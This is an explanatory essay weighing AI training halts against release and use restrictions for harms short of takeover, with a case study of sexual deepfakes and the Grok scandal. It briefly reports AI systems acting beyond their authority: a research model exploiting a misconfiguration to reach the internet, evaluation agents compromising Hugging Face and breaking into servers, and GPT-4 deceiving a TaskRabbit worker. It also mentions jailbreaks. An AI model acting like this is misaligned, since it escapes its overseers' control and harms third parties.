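# Halting AI training or restricting deployment: which suits the risks that do not involve AI takeover

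## Where AI harms arise and where they can be restrained

People can try to limit the harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways, by halting the training of new models or by restricting what people do with existing ones. The debate over both is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's strongest Claude models.

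Calls to halt AI training often rest on harms that are already visible, such as fraud, lost jobs, or chatbots that make a vulnerable person's troubles worse. Critics object that these harms come from the use of existing models, so a training halt is poorly targeted at them. Supporters answer that each new flagship model widens the harms, so halting training limits them. Both claims concern when in a model's life harm arises, and that differs a good deal from one harm to another.

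### Harms that need no takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over institutions, infrastructure or armed force against people's wishes, and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. Fear of a takeover motivates many calls to halt training. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human instructions could become hard to control once its abilities outran people's understanding of it. Halting training is a logical response to this risk, because such a system could be dangerous before its developer had sold access to anyone, and limits on customers would do little against it.

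Other harms do not involve an AI takeover. People may misuse a model to break into a computer network or make sexual images of a classmate. Firms may hire fewer staff because software does part of the work, without breaking any law. Persuasive or false material from chatbots may damage public debate. A chatbot may also harm its own user, for instance by encouraging dependence in someone who is isolated.

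Unauthorised actions by a model complicate the mismatch argument, because they can happen before the model is released to the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes severe cyber harm caused by malicious people using the model from harm caused by the model acting outside its authority. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that breaks into a company's servers during a test does damage that nobody asked for, but this is very far from controlling a society. Several such incidents came to light in 2026, some involving models that had not yet been released to the public.

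### From pretraining to everyday use

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, turns these methods into products that people can use. Diffusion is the spread of their use through firms, institutions and households. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, the next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and the uptake of that tool by law firms is diffusion. AI companies divide the invention stage further, as OpenAI's publications about GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 show.

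Pretraining is the long, costly first stage, in which a model gains its general abilities from very large amounts of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the training text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and lists web pages that OpenAI's crawler began collecting in about 2013. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the run was the company's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI models run, at a site in Texas.

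A model has no users during pretraining, so little can go wrong for the public. Disputes over copyright and personal data can begin here, however, because the developer has to gather the training data. The risk of theft also begins here, since anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, has the model. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The developer can stop pretraining at any time. A government or a chip supplier could probably stop it too, because a run of this size needs a lot of scarce hardware that is hard to hide.

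Post-training comes after pretraining, is cheaper, and shapes how the model behaves and what it does well. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automated process rewards the better attempts. Post-training can also reduce harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes training it not to engage in romantic roleplay with users under 18 or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals), against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison needs some care because OpenAI says in the system card that it designed the prompts in a similar set of tests to defeat earlier models, so those models' lower scores are unsurprising.

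The reinforcement learning stage of training gives a model its first real chance to act on the outside world, because it often lets the model write and run code. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident.

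Testing and training partly overlap. OpenAI collected training data for its Astra model until 6 August 2026. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The threshold means roughly that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

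Testing AI systems for hacking ability can itself cause harm. In July, agents running one such evaluation for OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a developer's safeguards, but the developer decides what to do about them. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

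Staff then use the model inside the company, often as a coding agent, before any customer does. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and then restricted its use for an initial period. Anthropic has announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The companies set these rules themselves, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that federal law require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release.

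Releasing a model gives people outside the developer access to it, and so the means to misuse it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. A developer can also decide not to release a model it has already trained. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Governments increasingly want a say over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release, which the article says would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

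Harm can also arise after release, as models are built into products and spread into use, even when the underlying model is old and simple. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that was meant to predict sepsis. It had looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would not be available in time for an early warning. Halting frontier training would not have prevented this harm, but Epic, a hospital or a regulator could have stopped it. Many people can intervene at this stage, including employers, schools, doctors, parents and courts, although none of them can stop every use at once.

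### Three kinds of restraint

A training halt stops the training of models more capable than today's, either for a time or indefinitely. Anthropic, for example, recently delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, that smaller research continued, and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security.

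Halts can also apply to post-training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. After the internet-access incident in September, OpenAI paused training again for 11 days and also suspended internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. All these halts were voluntary and short, and each applied to only one company, so they are weak evidence of how a general halt would work.

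A release restriction limits who may use a trained model or which of its abilities they may use. In 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

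*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) lists other methods: staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually; access only through an API, which keeps the model on the developer's own servers; and terms of service under which the developer cuts off customers who break the rules. The paper calls these "diffusion interventions", although they come before most of what Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion.

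A use restriction bans or sets conditions on a particular application of AI, whichever model is used. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. Financial regulators introduced others, such as circuit breakers, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated trading may have played a part. Circuit breakers suspend trading when prices move too sharply, whatever software places the orders.

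People often use "deployment restrictions" to mean both release restrictions and use restrictions. A release restriction binds one developer's model and depends on that developer keeping control of access. A use restriction covers every model, including old and foreign ones, but someone must be able to detect and punish the forbidden use.

### What a halt leaves running

Training a model and running it are separate operations. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and producing an answer, which engineers call inference, needs only the weights and some chips. A training halt therefore leaves every existing model running. Some proposals are designed to do this. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote a plan for a ten-year halt, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that chip makers would switch to chips that run existing models efficiently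 but are of no practical use for training new ones.

Product development can also continue during a training halt. On 29 September 2026, during its 11-day pause, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Firms that had not yet found a use for the models of 2025 could also keep looking for one throughout a halt. Whether this matters for a given harm depends on how much of that harm present models have yet to cause, which for job loss could be most of it.

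An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can add filters, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The copy keeps the refusals it learned in post-training, but a user with modest skill can often train them away, and nobody can recall the copies. Particle News' *OpenAI indefinitely delays open weight model launch* reports that OpenAI gave the inability to recall released weights as a reason for caution when it postponed its open-weight model in 2025 for further safety tests.

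A release restriction on an open-weight model has to come before publication. Afterwards, the only protections left are restrictions on use and whatever defences potential victims can put up. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect without anyone having decided to release them, which is one reason OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra.

### Three questions to ask of each harm

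Whether a training halt would have prevented a harm depends on which model caused it and when the halt began. A halt could not have prevented harm from a model that was already on sale or whose weights were already circulating. A sufficiently early halt would have prevented all such harms, because every harmful model was once in training, so the fair comparison is with a halt at a time when people were actually asking for one.

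In OpenAI's own tests, Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but responds more safely to teenagers, so a newer generation may worsen some harms and reduce others. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on his essay with Kapoor, pairs each stage with its own measure: benchmarks for models, uplift studies (which compare people's work with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that follows. A higher benchmark score shows greater ability, but it is weaker evidence that more people are coming to harm unless one of the later measures also changes.

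A training halt could have prevented a given harm only if the harm depended on a model that did not yet exist when the halt began. A release restriction could have prevented it only if the developer still controlled access to the model, and a use restriction only if someone could see the harmful use and stop it. Some harms meet more than one of these conditions, and a few may meet none.

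## The 2023 pause letter and the objection that it restrained the wrong stage

The best-known call to halt AI training is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose one if the companies could not agree quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

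### What the signatories wanted

The signatories made much of their case by asking whether people should let machines flood public debate with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. The last two are worries about AI takeover. When critics accused the signatories of choosing the wrong remedy, they were mainly talking about harms like propaganda and job loss, which do not require a takeover.

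The proposed pause was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that it would not affect systems already on the market, and that very few developers could train models large enough to fall under it. The FAQs suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, which most researchers regard as a good proxy for a model's power. The letter itself did not define power or give a method of verification, as the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

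The signatories also asked for measures besides a halt. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, and researchers were to make existing systems more accurate and transparent. Governments were to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, promote watermarks on synthetic material, make companies liable for harm and fund institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption. The objection about the wrong stage applies to the halt but hardly to liability and watermarks, which act on models after release.

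No halt followed the letter. The Guardian (2023) reported in September that more than 30,000 people had signed it, but that it had not affected the development of the largest models. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among technology companies and said he had not expected them to stop. So nobody has seen how a six-month halt across the industry would affect propaganda or jobs.

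### The critics' answers on each harm

Kapoor and Narayanan replied within days in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, safety and effects on work were among the main risks of AI, but objected that in each case the signatories had picked a speculative future version of the problem and ignored the version already hurting people.

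They argued that false propaganda is easy to produce but hard to distribute. They had seen no prominent use of open-source language models for disinformation, though models capable of writing it had been available for a while. They worried more about careless use by people with no bad intent. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A pause on models beyond GPT-4 would not have helped readers who had acted on those articles. The lack of prominent disinformation campaigns is weaker evidence than the CNET case, because the most capable chatbots had been public for only a few months.

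On jobs, Kapoor and Narayanan thought the signatories had taken OpenAI's claims at face value. The letter cites OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, but a good score on a bar exam is weak evidence that a model would be useful in a law firm. Kapoor and Narayanan instead expected power to shift from workers to a few companies. Companies that build image generators had already taken artists' work without pay or credit, and workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. "Pausing new AI development does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models," they wrote. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

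They pointed to security rather than loss of control. Users had already got almost every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details, and an attacker might one day hijack an AI assistant to leak personal data or shut down systems. None of this required more capable models. That is true of the weakness they described, in which the AI system is the victim of the attack, but not of the hacking ability that OpenAI found in Astra in 2026, because the newer model is a much better attacker than the older one.

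The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published another reply, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. The letter's organisers had cited that paper to support their case. Bender and her co-authors answered that the letter addressed none of three harms already under way: worker exploitation and the taking of data to build AI products, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products generate.

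Their objection is only partly about the stage at which a harm arises. Companies gather data and hire people to label it while developing a model, so a halt would have stopped them from taking some more data, although it would not have compensated anyone. Bender also listed the energy that large models consume, some of which goes into training. She and her colleagues mostly objected that the signatories blamed the power of the models instead of the conduct of the companies.

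The AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed the pause for a different reason. He wrote on Twitter that new applications were already helping people in education, health care and food, and that only governments could enforce a moratorium, which would set a terrible precedent. His objection is to the harm a halt would do, so it would apply even if the halt restrained the right stage.

### Why people signed

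Two researchers interviewed or surveyed 37 of the experts who signed the letter. Many neither expected nor advocated a halt, and existential risk was not their main concern. All of them, however, thought that companies were developing and releasing advanced systems far too quickly. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers a reason to slow down despite the competition. Others wanted regulators to act sooner, or wanted the public to stop seeing AI as either a mortal threat or a solution to everything.

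They described mostly familiar harms, including convincing falsehoods, people's tendency to bond with even simple chatbots, abuse of open-source models, and job losses too rapid for society to absorb comfortably. They traced all of these to the hasty deployment of models that nobody fully understands, yet the letter they signed called for a pause in training. The 37 interviewees are a small sample of the more than 27,000 signatories, and people who agree to an interview may differ from the rest. Even so, the number of signatures is poor evidence that experts had compared a training halt with release restrictions and preferred the halt.

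### The mismatch argument

Kapoor and Narayanan did not set out their objection step by step in 2023, but it can take this form:

1. Misinformation, job loss, fraud and similar harms arise when people and organisations use AI systems.
2. The models already in use can cause these harms.
3. A training halt leaves those models in use and lets firms go on building products with them.
4. A restraint suits a harm only if it acts on whatever causes the harm.
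5. Therefore a training halt suits these harms poorly, and rules on use, product safety and liability suit them better.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, accepted much of this objection. In its answers to critics, it wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harms such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers.

The objection is convincing for harm that is already happening. For future harm, it holds only if newer models would add little to what existing models can do or are already doing. Otherwise, a halt might prevent a great deal of future harm even though it did nothing about present harm. The slowdown proposals of late 2026 also depend on whether newer models would add much, and most of the later argument between the two sides has been about this question.

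In 2024 a version of the mismatch argument helped to defeat SB 1047, a California bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill did not halt training, but it required a developer to write a safety plan and have the ability to shut the model down before training began. The legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message he objected that the bill took no account of whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This is close to premise 1, that harm depends on use.

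Newsom also complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A legislature could meet that separate objection by regulating the training of small models as well. He agreed with the bill's supporters that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, sceptics of catastrophic AI risk came together as a camp in 2024, especially during the fight over this bill. Some were companies protecting their interests. Many of the others thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, based on premises that reasonable people could reject.

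### Separate arguments for jobs and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their stages of technological progress in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they wrote that they see benefits and risks "as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They concluded that the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly affect AI's impact on society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" in their title does not mean unimportant.

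On jobs, they argue that AI spreads slowly. A firm has to turn a new ability into a product, find out where it fails, reorganise its work and satisfy regulators, and much of what its staff know isn't written down for a model to learn from. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If firms are this slow, job losses over the next few years depend mainly on what they do with models they already have.

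Misuse needs a different argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with phishing, where a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, so training it to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly propose that suppliers screen orders for dangerous materials. They add that better models also help defenders, who can use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Holding back AI development could therefore leave defenders worse off while determined attackers trained their own tools.

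In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, a May essay, Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the argument about jobs. Economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages had risen even for radiologists, once a standard example of a threatened profession. He was much less persuaded about safety. He described the fear that models will soon help build better models, and noted that cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets.

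Kapoor and Narayanan answered him on 21 May in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. They stressed that they had made two arguments. The one about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion. The one about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They explained that they kept the two apart because an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adopt anything. They had already written, in a 2025 guide to the original essay in their newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, that a reader could coherently accept one argument and reject the other.

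Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is therefore no reason to discount the risk from a model that helps criminals break into them. The mismatch argument is missing the premise that newer models would add little harm, and for misuse that premise has to rest on the claim that defenders will keep up.

Kapoor and Narayanan support that claim partly by pointing to older bug-finding software, which defenders learned to use well. They also argue that restricting access to powerful models gains little time, because the methods for building AI are widely known and a hostile state can match the best models within months. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan think a few months' delay would help much less than better security in the places that lack it.

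Several of their admissions weaken this case. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended and will be at real risk. They also accept that governments have done little to build resilience, which they blame on the difficulty of coordinating many agencies and private bodies. They grant that limits on access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But if a few months' warning is useful before a release, it could be useful during a training halt too. The halt has the greater drawback because nobody has the new model, while a release restriction can leave selected defenders with access to it.

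The 2026 essay is mainly about limits on release, but its test for "extraordinary" government action also applies to training halts. An intervention needs more justification if it is precautionary, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A government-ordered halt would meet the first two conditions almost by definition. Whether it met the third would depend on how the government imposed it.

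### The next-generation reply

Supporters of a halt have their own argument about time. Pieced together from the letter, the organisers' answers to critics and later attacks on the "normal technology" view, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Each new generation of models can do things that the previous one could not, and some of these abilities create new harms or enlarge existing ones.
2. Nobody, including the developers, can reliably predict what the new abilities will be.
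3. Institutions adapt more slowly than developers train new models.
4. Therefore a training halt limits the growth of harm and gives institutions time to catch up, even though it does not remove the harm that present models cause.

People can accept this argument and still agree that present harms come from present models. The Future of Life Institute said that work on current harms and work on more powerful systems were not mutually exclusive. It singled out new training because AI systems were growing more powerful, with no known upper limit, and because malicious people could use them and ordinary consumers might be misled. The signatories had also written that confidence in a system's safety should increase with the size of its potential effects, and that a pause would give society a chance to adapt.

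The institute's examples were not well chosen for this purpose. It mentioned a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-design model to design biochemical weapons, a test in which GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out), and a report of someone who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot described as a GPT clone. The pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, so it would not have applied to any of the three. The examples are some evidence that capable models can do unexpected damage, but they do not show that the next generation will do more.

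The claim that models improve faster than institutions adapt is the strongest part of the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that institutions are slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, argues that they draw the wrong lesson from this, because slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and is weak evidence about how far-reaching the technology is. It also argues that smartphones and social media, which spread in years, are better comparisons than personal computers or electricity. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes the assumption that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. If an AI system could do a job without the firm having to reorganise around it, the history of factory motors would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

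Not all critics of the "normal technology" view want a halt. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, and warns against slowing defensive work while adversaries press ahead. Thompson, as Kapoor and Narayanan read him, supports rules that would stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, which would be a restriction on release. Someone may therefore believe that each generation of models is more harmful than the last and still prefer to let developers train them under security controls.

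A reviewer for Jotwell takes another position between the two camps, and thinks the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws against misinformation, deepfakes or job displacement, whether these come from today's models or from the more powerful ones expected soon. This helps the next-generation reply a little, because the reviewer treats a stronger model as a reason for more law, but those laws would still mostly govern use.

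### The dispute as arithmetic

The two arguments disagree about whether harm is growing because models can do more or because more people use them. In a simple model, harm is C times A, where C is the share of some harmful kind of task that models can carry out and A is the share of potential users who use them for such tasks. There is no harm unless both are above zero, and a rise in either makes the other matter more.

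Suppose, with invented figures, that C is 20% and A is 20%. Harm is then 4% of its maximum. Over the next year, C rises to 30% and A to 25%.

| | C | A | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| A year later, no restraint | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| A year later, training halted | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| A year later, use frozen | 30% | 20% | 6% |

Without any restraint, harm rises by 3.5 percentage points. The halt prevents 2.5 points of that rise and the freeze on use prevents 1.5. These add up to more than 3.5 because both include the half point that comes from C and A rising together. Neither restraint reduces harm below its starting level of 4%, and opponents of the mismatch argument accept this part of it.

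The halt does better here only because C grows by a half and A by a quarter. If the two rates were swapped, harm would reach 6% with a halt and 5% with frozen use. If A doubled to 40% during a halt, harm would be 8%, more than in the original case with no restraint. For an image model that can already make any fake picture its user wants, C has little room to rise, so a halt achieves almost nothing.

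Slow diffusion alone does not establish the mismatch argument. If A barely moves, nearly all the growth in harm comes from C, which is a reason to halt training. Narayanan and Kapoor also need to claim that a new ability adds to harm only once firms have built it into their work. For jobs, C would then be the ability of the products firms have installed, which may be years behind the best model. If that lag is two years, a halt that begins today would not change job losses for the first two years.

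The formula also wrongly treats C and A as independent. Better models attract more users, so a halt would probably slow adoption somewhat. But developers with no new model to train might put their money and staff into products and sales, which would raise A. They could also raise C by giving existing models better tools, which requires no new pretraining. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted in 2023 that new abilities and new risks would come mainly from the applications built around models.

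For some kinds of misuse, A hardly matters, because a tiny share of users can cause most of the damage. One competent group with access to a dangerous model may be enough to shut down a hospital's computers. In these cases, the gap between what attackers can do and what defenders can stop is a more useful measure, and a new model changes what both sides can do. A new model may also come with better safeguards, so C, as a measure of harmful tasks, could fall from one generation to the next.

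The evidence also lags. Surveys and economic statistics mostly record the effects of models that firms and households adopted some time ago, so harm could keep rising for a year or more after a successful halt. A government that waited for clear evidence of harm before halting would act after the models responsible had already spread.

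## Sexual deepfakes made with models already in circulation

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Most are made with models that spread well before lawmakers acted. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as an open-weight model, so nobody could recall it. The US Congress passed a federal law on such images in 2025, and an EU ban on the systems that make them began to apply on 2 December 2026.

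### A downloaded model and a few photographs

A general image model can draw a convincing human body but not the likeness of a particular classmate or colleague, so a user trains it a little further on photographs of that person. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that the user loads alongside them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that this took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. The developer had already paid for the pretraining, which is the expensive part. Stability AI included a filter against sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

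In a study at the Oxford Internet Institute, Hawkins and colleagues examined how many of these adapted models were available to download. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80% were LoRAs. The researchers then took 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They judged by hand, from each name and description, whether the maker intended the model to depict a real person. They counted 2,083 such models, 96% of which depicted women.

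These are counts of models, and nobody knows how many images people made with the models. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no pictures, so they could not check how sexual or realistic the results would be. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such words because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people. The study also missed all models that their makers kept private. The download figure is weak evidence of the number of victims, but it shows that the tools for making deepfakes were easy to obtain.

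*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) analyzes 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images. It identifies 24,105 fakes, a third of them videos. Detection software attributed 42% of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and two thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The data cover only one forum, and the software may have misattributed some items, but the most common image models on the board were several years old.

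About 56% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research. The real change is probably smaller, because much of the earlier research covered a site that allowed only fakes of celebrities.

### Grok on X

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), is a closed model that also replies to posts on Musk's social network X. According to Newswav, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photographs with Grok. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the flood of sexual images to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. People then told the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs, and its account posted the results publicly.

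The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Using AI software, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total, and the centre estimated that some 23,000 of them showed children. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

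"Sexualised" is a broad term, and users asked for bikinis and suggestive poses as well as nudity. The available counts also conflict. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour, which is lower than the average of about 11,400 an hour that the centre's estimate implies for the whole period. Either the counts included different things or one of the figures is wrong. Even by the lowest count, the abuse was on a very large scale.

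X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks against undressing people on 14 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people after that. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when the user said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described material still on the platform. By October the company had also blocked British users of the separate app from making or viewing pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

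Regulators opened cases quickly but then moved slowly. On 26 January the European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online platforms. *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (Nairametrics, 2026) quotes the Commission's questions, including whether X sent it a risk assessment before building Grok's functions into the platform. A Commission official said that X's new limits did not settle the wider concerns (Ta Nea, *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ*, 2026).

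The British regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation in January. In October it announced that it would decide, on the evidence it had gathered, whether X had complied with the Online Safety Act. It had not yet issued even a provisional finding. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. On this record, enforcement looks like the larger problem, since X already had a duty to assess the risks when the feature appeared.

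### What each restraint covers, and whether it worked

Under the EU ban, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market in order to make such images, or put one on the market without reasonable safety measures against them, and nobody deploying a system may use it to make them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The requirement for safety measures matters most for a general product like Grok, and it extends the ban beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also explains. The Council and the European Parliament added the ban, which the Commission had not proposed, in 2026. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the pressure for it to the Grok scandal.

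Milder images may escape the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that altering a picture does not count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the person's intimate parts than the original did. Some of Grok's bikini pictures might be lawful under this rule. Regulators will also struggle to apply the ban to an anonymous person who runs a downloaded model at home. The ban has not applied long enough to show any effect.

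The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or computer-generated, and requires platforms to remove them on notice. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested its early effect. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, shut down. On each of three other sites, they compared the sections for fake images with a "synthetic control", a mix of the site's other pornography sections weighted to match the earlier trend in the fake section.

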